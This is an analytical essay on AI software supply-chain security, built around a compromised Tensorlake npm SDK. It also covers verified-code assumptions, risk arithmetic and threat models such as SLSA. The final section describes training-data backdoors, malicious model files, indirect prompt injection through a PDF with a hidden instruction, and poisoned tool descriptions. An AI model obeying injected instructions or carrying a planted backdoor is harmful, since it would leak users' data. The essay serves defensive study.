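# Human error and supply-chain weaknesses as limits on the security of AI software

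## The question and the parts of an AI software system

An AI software system consists of a model and the code, data, tools, servers and accounts used to build and run it. Much of this usually comes from outside the organisation that runs the system. The system's supply chain is everything made by others that goes into building, delivering or running it. Security depends partly on technical design, such as encryption or the isolation of untrusted code, and partly on what developers and operators do each day, including where they keep passwords, what they install and which servers they leave open to the internet. Even when the design is sound, a lapse in this daily work by them or a supplier can let an attacker in.

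Tensorlake, a company that sells sandboxes for AI agents, faced a version of this problem in October 2026. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step and carries it out, often by writing and running code. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep the code or agent inside it from reaching anything else. In *Sandboxes for Agents*, Tensorlake promises customers that "LLM-generated code can't touch your host", meaning the customer's own machine. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. According to Tensorlake's documentation, an agent that installs packages or changes files does so inside the sandbox, not on the developer's laptop.

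Developers can use Tensorlake's software development kit to create sandboxes from within their own programs. The kit is available for the programming languages Python and TypeScript (Tensorlake, *Frequently asked*). On 8 October, a malicious version of the TypeScript kit, numbered 0.5.144, appeared on npm, the main public registry from which developers install JavaScript and TypeScript packages. The security firm Socket published a warning the same day, *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026). The malicious version contained a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals credentials and uses them to copy itself into other packages.

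Installing the kit was enough to start the worm. The package contained a preinstall hook, an instruction that npm carries out automatically at the start of an installation, and the hook launched the malware. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), stresses that the attackers did not break Tensorlake's sandboxing. Tensorlake had promised to contain code that a model writes, but the harmful code arrived in the kit that developers use to reach the sandboxes. Developers install the kit outside any sandbox, on the workstations, application servers and build machines where the valuable keys are.

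Someone pushed the malicious files to the main branch of Tensorlake's code under a maintainer's name on 7 October, and about a day later the project's ordinary release process published them in an official release, according to an analysis by the security firm StepSecurity relayed in The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, Antipov's (2026) report for the Russian site SecurityLab, adds that the release carried a valid provenance attestation, a signed record of where, how and from which source a piece of software was built. The attestation accurately recorded the build's origin but did not show whether the source code was safe. Neither Antipov nor Mishcon de Reya explains how the attackers came to act under the maintainer's name, so attributing the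 case to a leaked key or a tricked employee would be a guess.

The damage was probably small. Socket caught the release about 11 minutes after publication, and the kit averages around 12,000 downloads a week, so roughly a dozen downloads would have occurred before detection if they arrive evenly. However, the release was removed somewhat later, and a worm can spread from a single build machine with the right keys. Cleanup was also unusually risky because the malware left behind a monitor that checked a stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds and could delete the owner's home directory if the owner cancelled the token. Cancelling a stolen token at once is normally the correct response, but here the advice was to isolate the machine and remove the monitor first.

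The case raises, but does not answer, the question of whether everyday practice limits the security of AI software more than technical design does. A developer who installed version 0.5.144 that morning was doing something routine, which is hard to call an error. It was a design decision to have npm run a package's script on installation, and another to have the release process publish whatever is on the main branch. Practice and design are hard to separate even in this one short incident, and doing so requires a closer look at how software gets from the person who writes it to a running service.

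### From a laptop to a running service

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that answers customers' emails, and a developer wants it to read PDF attachments as well.

She starts on her laptop, which already holds many credentials. A credential, also called a secret, is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. Hers would typically include a token for GitHub, where the company keeps its code, keys for the company's cloud account, and an SSH key for logging in to servers. Her browser holds saved passwords and open sessions. If she uses an AI coding assistant, its settings files may hold more credentials, typically API keys, which let a program use a paid service, and credentials for the outside tools that the assistant can call. The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026) describes malware from July 2026 that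 targeted these settings files.

When a developer installs a PDF reader instead of writing one, the reader becomes a dependency, meaning outside software that her program needs. The reader also brings in its own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, which she will probably never look at. An installation script has the same access as the installing process, which on a laptop often means everything the user can open.

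AI coding agents increasingly install software packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Bloom Security's estimate that agents install close to 350 packages a month on developer machines, not counting dependencies, and that usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer. This is a security company's estimate from a few dozen organisations, but even if it is several times too high, agents still install more packages than a busy person would vet by hand.

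Once the change works, she commits it (records it as a new version) and pushes it to the company's code store on GitHub. The store keeps every earlier version, so if she once committed a file containing a key and removed the key the next day, anyone who can read the store can still find it in the history. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* covers an October 2026 campaign whose malware searched each project's complete history for keys, including keys to AI services.

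The push triggers the build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish software, often called CI/CD. On GitHub, a pipeline consists of workflows, which are files stored alongside the code, so a person who can change the code can often change the pipeline too. The pipeline needs credentials to fetch private code, upload packages and start servers for the company. The build machine therefore holds cloud keys, deployment tokens and a full copy of the source, and every dependency the pipeline installs runs on that same machine.

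The package is then published to a registry. An internal service like this one would normally go to a private registry, while a kit meant for customers, like Tensorlake's, goes to a public one. Either registry has to verify that the uploader is authorized. The older method uses a long-lived publishing token stored in the pipeline's settings or on a maintainer's laptop. Since July 2025 npm has offered an alternative called Trusted Publishing, which doesn't require a long-lived token that could leak. A maintainer specifies in npm which GitHub project and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

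Bloom still found a flaw in it. Npm identified the GitHub project by its name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub puts in the token. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the project, the old name could become available, and a stranger who registered it could publish new versions of the package without stealing anything. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has shipped fixes, and Help Net Security reports that nobody knows whether attackers ever used the flaw. Maintainers had little reason to suspect that a routine change like renaming a project could expose their packages.

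Finally, a server fetches the finished software and starts it. The agent now needs a connection to the customer database, a cloud identity and, unless the model runs in-house, a key for the model provider. Components between the agent and the model hold especially many such keys. One is LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway for requests to different providers' models, which attackers compromised in March 2026 and again in October. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites Socket's warning that an affected installation can run alongside model providers' keys, cloud identities and database connection details.

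The agent is a further complication because it reads emails from strangers and acts on them. It needs access to the company's services, but Cloudflare writes in *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* that agents "can't be trusted with credentials". Cloudflare therefore adds the credential to a request at the network layer, so the agent can make the call without ever having access to the key.

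The steps also form a loop. A thief who steals a publishing token from a laptop can use it to put a package into the registry, which then reaches other people's laptops. Shai-Hulud automated this loop. After finding an npm token, it downloaded the victim's packages, added itself to them, raised their version numbers and published them.

### Slips, mistaken judgements and shortcuts

People can get something wrong at any of these points, and "human error" covers acts that have little in common. The developer with the key can err in three ways. She makes a slip, an act she did not intend, when she means to commit three files but also commits a fourth, the settings file with the key in it. An hour later she notices, deletes the file and considers the matter closed. This is a mistaken judgement, because she meant to delete the file but wrongly believed that this would remove the key from the code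 store. A colleague then tells her that the store's history still contains the key, so she now knows that it needs rotation (replacing it with a new credential) and revocation (making the old one stop working). She takes a knowing shortcut when she leaves this until Monday because three services use the key and the release is due on Friday.

A scanner that blocks commits containing keys might have caught the slip, but it would not have prevented the wait until Monday. An explanation would have corrected the false belief. A system that lets people replace a key in a minute, or makes keys expire automatically, is the more likely remedy for the shortcut.

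Organisations take shortcuts too, sometimes for decent reasons. In Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*, Raj Shastrakar of Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that firms may encourage experimentation by giving developers broad access to AI platforms, with high spending limits and the power to create new keys. A manager who does that accepts a risk in return for speed. Her decision was a shortcut if she understood the size of the risk and a mistaken judgement if she did not, but an outsider cannot tell which. The same is true of the unreviewed packages that coding agents install, because some of the people in charge have decided not to review them and others do not know that there is anything to review. A count of leaked keys or unreviewed packages therefore shows how common the outcome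 is but gives little evidence of which kind of error produced it.

An error is also distinct from the attack that exploits it. A key in a public code repository harms nobody until somebody uses it. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* describes an attack on Trivy, a popular tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, in which the error was a misconfigured workflow. A group known as TeamPCP exploited the workflow to steal an access token. Three weeks later, in March 2026, it used the token to plant malicious code under 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on. Revoking the token during those three weeks would have stopped what followed. The exposure window of a leaked credential is the period during which it works, and that of a malicious package is the period during which people can install it.

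Attacks often leave better evidence than the errors that let them happen. The malicious files at Tensorlake are on record, along with their timing and behaviour, but how the attackers got in is not. The entry point is also uncertain for the jscrambler malware, which searched for AI tools' settings files. The Hacker News reports that the attackers had taken over either an npm account or the build pipeline, but investigators had not established which. Any figure for the share of breaches caused by "human error" therefore depends a good deal on how whoever compiles it classifies such cases.

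### Four views of where the limit lies

The oldest and most familiar view is that people are the weakest part of a system's security. Its supporters think that encryption and isolation mostly work, but that staff lose access tokens and install software they should not. They would focus on training, rules and supervision.

An opposing view is that errors are symptoms of bad design. When many competent people make the same mistake with the same tool, the tool is at fault, and blaming the last person who used it doesn't prevent the next person from making the same mistake. Supporters of this view could cite npm's reliance on project names.

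Some engineers would rather take people out of the process because they think strong technical guarantees can remove most human steps and the errors that come with them. In March 2026, attackers poisoned the Python software development kit of Telnyx, a communications company. Telnyx then switched to Trusted Publishing, so its releases no longer depend on a long-lived credential, according to Akamai.

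Others assume that some failure is inevitable and focus on containing the damage. The security firm CloudSEK, quoted in Business Standard, observes that a malicious package can disappear within minutes while the credentials it copied stay usable for weeks or months. The software company Grafana Labs responded to a supply-chain attack on the company by moving to short-lived tokens with narrower permissions, and it has begun to split up its code repositories.

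## What theory says about sound designs and their assumptions

The strongest guarantee technical design can offer is a mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and prove that the code meets it. A program called a proof checker then checks every step. Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, a proof covers every possible input. Of all technical designs, formally verified ones should therefore have the best chance of making up for careless practice.

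Every such proof, however, shows only that the property holds if the assumptions hold. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain in *BP* why this condition is unavoidable. A proof is a deduction about a model of the system, while a claim that a real system is secure is about the world, and observation can overturn it. Most models assume, for example, that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program changes cells it never wrote to by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones, so the machine is open to attack even though the proof remains logically valid.

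People easily miss the condition. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4, the best-known verified operating-system kernel, alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explains on its own website that the proofs do not guarantee this. The condition is also hard to understand properly. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported that he needed about a week to understand what seL4's main theorem claims.

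### The assumptions behind seL4

A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls which programs may use which parts of memory. The developers of the seL4 kernel proved that its C code meets its specification, and for some types of processor they extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs. According to seL4's summary, the proofs rule out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

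seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers took for granted. They assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper starting state. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, nobody may have tampered with it, and the kernel has to manage the processor's caches correctly. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and these must not overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need verification too. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, which means that an attacker might still learn something by measuring how long operations take.

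Virtual memory, which keeps programs out of each other's memory, is a more awkward case. The developers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet for their memory model to be correct, and proved that it meets them. The proof checker cannot detect a missing condition, and the developers acknowledge "potential for human error" here. They also assume that their logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but they worry much less about these assumptions.

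The list of things that seL4's users must trust can shrink. In Klein (2009), it still included the compiler, the program that translates source code into binary code. The developers have since added an automatic tool that checks the compiler's output on supported processors. They think further work could in theory remove every item on the list, although some assumption about the physical world will always remain.

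A short list of assumptions is very useful to a security reviewer, who can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of C. But the proofs cover only the kernel. If an operator configures a machine so that an email-reading agent can open the whole customer database, a correct kernel will allow it. The proofs also don't cover who holds the key that signs the next update.

### Bugs around verified code

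In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar). In distributed systems like these, several servers must keep their data consistent. The researchers read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

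The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, but found none. By contrast, a single year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use contained 12 protocol bugs.

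Most of the shim bugs made servers crash or hang. One in Verdi was more obviously useful to an attacker, because it let a client hide extra commands inside an ordinary request. In IronFleet, the build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message. When the underlying prover crashed, the tool missed the crash report and accepted any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. The prover did crash, because somebody had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries by mistake.

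Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. A verified component fails only if a developer makes an error in the code and somebody also makes a matching error in the specification or the verifier, whereas a single error is enough to make the shim layer fail. They studied only three research prototypes and warn against generalising too far from them.

AI agents can now write verified software largely by themselves, but errors still turn up in much the same places. Ten agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent attacked this version with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that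 every Lean program relies on, and a crash in an unverified file parser. Lean (2026) released a fix for the overflow in April.

A wrong specification is harder to catch because the code may match it perfectly. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. Every proof succeeded, but one encryption routine packed two bits into each number, which was correct for the smallest version of the scheme but not the larger ones. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a public dispute with the developers of the verified cryptography library libcrux, reports two errors in that library's mathematical specification and one in a proof. Specifications also need checking, and in *SWE-Proof* (2026), where language models repair software and prove their repairs, a panel of language models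 does this. The paper calls the panel's verdicts "evidence rather than proof".

If code fails its proof shortly before a release, the team can fix the code or weaken the specification until the proof passes. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that the second choice is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as strictly as changes to code. It also warns that designers who trust the wrong component can write that mistake into the specification and then prove that the system meets it. The article still favours verification, partly because people who write a specification have to state early which parts of the system trust which others.

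### Anderson's cash machines and Thompson's compiler

A design also rests on a threat model, a statement of what needs protecting, from whom, and against which routes of attack. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson (1993) examined how the banking industry got its threat model wrong. Banks encrypted the personal identification numbers (PINs) for their cash machines and prepared for criminals with the skills of a government signals agency. Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks over withdrawals they denied making. He interviewed former bank staff and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature.

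The thieves had seldom attacked the encryption. Some watched people type their PINs and copied the account numbers from discarded receipts. One bank's branch manual included a 14-digit test sequence that made a cash machine pay out ten banknotes, and three years later the bank had a sudden run of losses. Another bank issued a circular abolishing the rule that two people must control unissued cards and PINs, supposedly to cut costs, and its losses rose tenfold.

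Anderson concluded that implementation errors and management failures caused most of the fraud. His evidence is a collection of cases he gathered while working for one side of a lawsuit, and he had no full count of frauds to compare them with. At least one of the cases also involved a design fault. A large British bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number, so a thief could put somebody else's account number on his own card and withdraw money with his own PIN. He didn't need to break the cipher, because the bank had used it badly. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) lists this among the banks' "bad design choices". Anderson partly blamed vendors for selling products that few of their customers had the skill to install and run.

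Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, challenged a different assumption, that a program does what its source code specifies. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack on the compiler in three stages.

He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source and can carry any amount of extra code. Next he showed that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source. To add a new symbol to the C compiler, a programmer has to write the symbol's numeric value in the source once. The compiled compiler then contains the value, so the programmer can remove the number from the source and later versions will still translate the symbol correctly.

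In the last stage he combined the two. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a password that only he knew. A second alteration made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both changes from the source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built from it would still contain them.

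Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would rule out almost all software, including nearly everything that the company with the email agent runs. A partial remedy is to rebuild the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results, which helps unless the attacker has compromised both compilers. In the Tensorlake case, unlike Thompson's, the malicious code was in the source, where a reader could have found it.

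### Adding up the routes

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose that a system has several possible routes, and that route i lets somebody in during a given year with probability p_i. Suppose also that the routes are independent, so that what happens on one does not change the odds on another. The system gets through the year only if every route holds, and the chance of that is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). The chance of at least one break-in is therefore

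P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

In an invented example, the yearly chances are 0.1% for a design flaw, 10% for a leaked credential, 8% for a poisoned dependency and 5% for a misconfiguration. If these are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (0.999 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95), or about 21.4%.

| Change to the system | Yearly chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| None | 21.42% |
| Design ten times better (0.01%) | 21.35% |
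| Perfect design (0%) | 21.34% |
| Half the credential risk (5%) | 17.05% |

On these numbers, a tenfold improvement in the design barely changes the total risk, while halving the credential risk cuts it by about a fifth. Closing a route completely lowers P by that route's probability times the chance that no other route leads to a compromise. That reduction can't exceed the route's own probability, so work on a 0.1% risk can lower P by at most 0.1 percentage points.

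The result depends entirely on the inputs. If the design flaw has a 20% chance and the other three routes 1% each, the total is 22.4%. Cutting the design flaw's chance tenfold, to 2%, would lower the total to 4.9%. The view that practice limits security is therefore supported by the arithmetic only where design flaws are the rarer way in.

The independence assumption has a limited effect in this example. A rushed team may well both leak keys and misconfigure servers, which would make the routes correlated. But however they are correlated, the chance of a break-in through at least one of the original four routes must lie between 10% (the largest individual chance) and 23.1% (the sum of all four). A larger omission is that P counts all break-ins equally, although some expose one test server and others expose every customer.

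"Design" in this example means flaws in the design of the system itself, such as a hole in a sandbox. But a design change can also reduce credential risk, for example if the company halves that risk by switching to tokens that expire within minutes. The calculation can show which route deserves attention first, but not whether the remedy should be better training or better engineering.

### Layers that fail together

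Layering safeguards helps the defender because an attacker has to get through all of them. If two safeguards each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail on the same attempt 0.25% of the time.

If there is also a 3% chance that the attacker holds a stolen credential that defeats both safeguards, the chance of getting through rises to 0.03 + (0.97 × 0.0025), or 3.2%, which is about 13 times as high. A third safeguard of the same quality lowers this only to 3.0% if the same credential opens it, but to 0.16% if the credential does not. An extra safeguard therefore helps far more when it depends on something that the others don't.

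Anderson came across a case in which two safeguards failed for the same reason. A bank kept the master keys of its security equipment on two memory chips so that no one person could have both. A maintenance engineer got both because the staff had turned over since anybody last used the chips, and those who remained didn't know the procedure. Stolen tokens have also defeated several approvals at once in software releases.

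Proof checkers have the same problem. In July 2026 somebody published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it because of a flaw in its kernel, the core part that checks proofs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that a second checker with independent code accepted the forgery too. A fix was available within a day of the diagnosis. The attack works only if a malicious program runs inside Lean, but importing a dependency can be enough for that, so a poisoned package could in principle corrupt the proof meant to verify the software.

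*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a more deliberate attempt at independence, in which AI agents built two verified checkers for each format of solver output. Disagreements between the checkers revealed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The paper still does not treat the checkers as independent, because using different tools to check their proofs limits shared errors only in that step. Nothing similar limits shared errors in the specifications, the trusted parsers or the reviews.

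### The weakest link and the system around it

In the formula, the view that people are the weakest link means that the p_i for human error is much larger than the others. Even if it is, that doesn't show that the person is to blame or that training is the remedy.

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasts two approaches to error in medicine. In the person approach, managers trace accidents to forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and respond with posters, new procedures, retraining and discipline. In the system approach, they expect errors even from good staff and ask why the defences failed. Reason notes that in aviation maintenance, investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless.

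Reason divides causes into active failures, which are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, and latent conditions, which designers and managers created earlier. For the developer who committed a settings file with a key in it, the active failure is the commit. The latent conditions might include a tool that keeps keys in a file next to the code, and a key shared by so many services that it is hard to replace. Individual active failures are hard to predict, but an organisation can look for latent conditions and fix them before anything goes wrong.

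James Reason compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm occurs when holes in many slices happen to line up. The model suits medicine better than security because, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes, it directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Attackers look for the holes, try again when they fail, and use a credential stolen at one layer to open the next. Failure rates taken from accidents will therefore tend to understate how often layers fail under attack.

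In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) provide evidence that security rules can cause unsafe behaviour. They collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the respondents said that they wrote their passwords down (the other half left the question blank). Some blamed rules that made them change passwords every month, which left them unable to remember the current one. Others picked passwords that were easy to guess, or numbered them in sequence. The rule was meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but Adams and Sasse concluded that it made the organisation less secure overall.

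The sample is small, the answers are self-reported, and office passwords in the 1990s differ from cloud keys on a developer's laptop. The findings also don't show that training is unnecessary. Many users had no idea how attackers guess passwords, and one thought his wife's maiden name was a safe choice. Adams and Sasse wanted security departments both to explain the threats and to design workable rules. Staff at the construction firm, who could see the threats for themselves, took exemplary care of their own passwords.

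If Adams and Sasse are right, the 10% figure for a leaked credential depends partly on how many credentials people have to handle and how hard it is to handle them properly. It also depends on attackers, who may turn to poisoned packages once keys become harder to steal, so securing one route can make an attack through another more likely.

Theory cannot supply the real probabilities. An organisation can still compare its options using rough estimates, but even the people who run a system may be badly wrong about how often it fails. In June 1992 a British minister put the error rate of cash machines at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's best guess was about 1 in 10,000, 150 times the minister's figure. The banks kept no central record of complaints, and branch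 staff were still turning away customers who came in to complain.

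## Threat models of the AI software supply chain

A threat model lists the routes by which an attacker could break in. A team needs this list before it can estimate how likely a break-in is by each route, and leaving a route out in effect assigns it a probability of zero. To make a threat model, the team writes down the assets it wants to protect, the attackers it expects, and what each attacker can already do. It then marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where code, data or control passes between parties that don't fully trust each other, and works out how each attacker could cross them to reach an asset.

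For the company with the email agent, the assets include the customer database, the cloud keys and the agent's own instructions. One boundary runs between the public package registry and the build machine, and another between the mail server, which accepts messages from anybody, and the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists seven kinds of attacker, from users who can only type prompts to insiders with access to logs and deployment settings. One person can play several of these roles. For example, an ordinary user could plant text on a public web page, wait for an agent to read it, and use the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

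Deciding how finely to divide the system takes judgement. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) starts a new stage wherever there is a material change in who has access, what is exposed, or how people reach it. It therefore separates two kinds of training that engineers often treat as one. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on sample questions and answers, which a dishonest data curator could corrupt, while preference-based alignment trains it on rankings of its answers, which a dishonest evaluator could corrupt. Batzolis and colleagues derived the resulting 32 stages by analysing earlier frameworks, not by testing them against attacks.

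### SLSA's stages, from source to use

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way from author to user. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and added protections for source code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, gives the most detailed account of the threats and goes further than version 1.2 on dependencies.

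The main defence is for whoever installs a package to check its provenance attestation, which the build service signs, against expectations recorded beforehand, such as the code repository, branch, build service and build steps. If an attacker builds the package from an altered copy of the code, the repository named in the attestation doesn't match the expected one and the check fails.

SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives a real attack for most stages. At the source stage, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a change that redirected cryptocurrency to themselves. Review by a second person could have caught it. The Tensorlake attack also belongs at this stage, because the malicious files were already on the main branch when the official build started. SLSA does not address cases where mandatory review fails because the reviewer is tricked, colludes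 with the attacker, or approves changes without reading them.

Every dependency has its own source, build and publication stages, so the same threats recur further up the chain. In the event-stream attack, someone who controlled an innocuous-looking dependency published a malicious version with no matching change in its source code. Checking the attestations of all dependencies would have revealed the mismatch, but most open-source projects don't yet publish attestations. The draft also covers installation scripts that steal credentials, and gives Shai-Hulud as the example. If such a script runs on a machine that holds the key for signing attestations, the attacker can steal the key and forge attestations. The draft therefore requires that no process that has run a dependency's code can access the key.

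Attackers broke into the build platform of the software company SolarWinds and installed a program that added malicious code during each build. About 18,000 customers downloaded the infected product, according to *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022). As with Thompson's compiler, a reader of the source code would have found nothing wrong. SLSA's remedy is to isolate builds from one another and generate the attestation where the build can't alter it.

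SLSA calls publication the easiest stage to attack. At Codecov, which makes a tool for measuring how much of a project's code its tests cover, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage customers downloaded the product from. Attackers also hijacked the account of a maintainer of eslint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, and used it to publish. An attacker who has stolen only upload rights doesn't get a matching attestation, so a customer who checks for one can refuse the package, but an attacker who can also trigger the official build is harder to stop.

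The last stage is use, where the person installing the software may pick the wrong package. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name close to a popular one, such as "dajngo" for the web framework django, so that people who mistype the name install the attacker's package. SLSA does not address this directly, since the wrong package may still have an accurate attestation. It also does not address an operator who leaves a default password in place.

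Dependency confusion can make an installer fetch a malicious package even when the user types every name correctly. PyTorch, a framework for building AI models, supplied a package called torchtriton from its own index for nightly (experimental) builds. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python package index. The installer gave PyPI precedence, so for about five days people who installed the nightly build could receive the attacker's package.

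SLSA classes dependency confusion as a package selection problem and describes the target as a "misconfigured victim". *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) instead classes the PyTorch case as an abuse of the installer's rules for choosing between sources. The category affects who appears to be at fault. The Python and JavaScript installers were open to dependency confusion but those for Go and Rust were not, which suggests that the tool's design largely determines whether developers can make this mistake.

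### What SLSA leaves out

The taxonomy by Ladisa, Plate and colleagues is a useful check on SLSA because it starts from the attacker's options instead of the available controls. It is an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it branching out below. Here the goal is to get other people to run malicious code placed in open-source software. An attacker can create a new malicious package, imitate the name of an existing one, or corrupt a legitimate one. The branches are alternatives, like the routes in the formula for total risk.

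Ladisa and colleagues identified 107 attack routes from 183 scientific works and a collection of blogs and incident reports, and linked them to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. The 2023 update lists 117 routes and counts the attacks that used each group of routes. Misleading names were the most common, with 26 attacks, while 25 attacks targeted distribution, 20 targeted code repositories, 14 targeted builds and 7 used entirely new malicious packages. SLSA therefore offers little protection against misleading names, the most common type at the time. These figures count each attack once, however many people it harmed, and the collection ended in February 2023, before Shai-Hulud.

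The tree also includes ways of gaining a maintainer's powers that SLSA addresses only indirectly. An attacker might earn a project's trust through months of useful work, or infect a maintainer's laptop through a malicious code editor plug-in. SLSA's controls can help if the attacker then tries to skip review or bypass the official build, but a small project cannot use them to judge whether a helpful new volunteer is honest.

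The original taxonomy excludes insiders, so it would not cover the SushiSwap contractor. The update partly covers insiders by including protestware, where maintainers use their own project to protest.

Ladisa and colleagues also asked 17 experts to rate 33 safeguards. Reviewing proposed changes got the highest average score for usefulness, 4.6 out of 5, though it helps only if the reviewer reads the change. For every main type of attack except newly created malicious packages, most of the 134 developers in a separate survey did not know whether they were protected. The researchers recruited both groups through professional contacts and referrals, so the participants may not be typical.

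### Routes that AI adds

In an AI system, data and ordinary text can change what the software does, so an attacker may not need to alter any code. The attacker's earliest opportunity is the training data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites research in which contaminating 0.01% of a training set was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. It also cites an estimate that poisoning a dataset collected from the web could cost as little as $60.

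Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Batzolis and colleagues point out that a model can behave well in its original form but differently after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Testing the original therefore doesn't reliably show how a quantized version will behave when a company deploys it. Outsiders also supply adapters, small files that modify an existing model. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used security guides, lists new adaptation methods of this kind as a risk in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*.

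Some model files can also run code when loaded. In February 2024 researchers reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A developer who thinks of a model as a large table of numbers has no reason to be as careful about loading one as about running a stranger's program.

Once the agent is running, attackers can also target it through its prompts. An attacker can send the company a PDF with a hidden instruction to forward another customer's records. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in material that it was only supposed to read. The attack can work even when the packages, the build and the weights are all exactly as their makers intended.

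Tool servers, which give agents access to outside services, are another route for attack. Many use a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OWASP (2025) counts poisoning these connections as a supply-chain vulnerability and cites an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server. Agents read a tool's description to decide when and how to use it, so whoever controls the description can influence the agent. The same applies to agent skills, which are add-ons that combine instructions with code. The harmful part of a malicious skill may be a single sentence in its instructions, even if the code is safe.

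SLSA is poorly suited to content that reaches an agent while it runs, such as emails, search results and descriptions from a remote tool server. Its dependency threats cover what goes into a build, and it treats software loaded at runtime as a separate product with its own threats. Usually nobody has built or published this content as a package, so there is no build for an attestation to describe.

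### The four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing supply-chain protections leave four gaps in AI systems: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability. They also measured the dependencies of 48 open-source AI projects.

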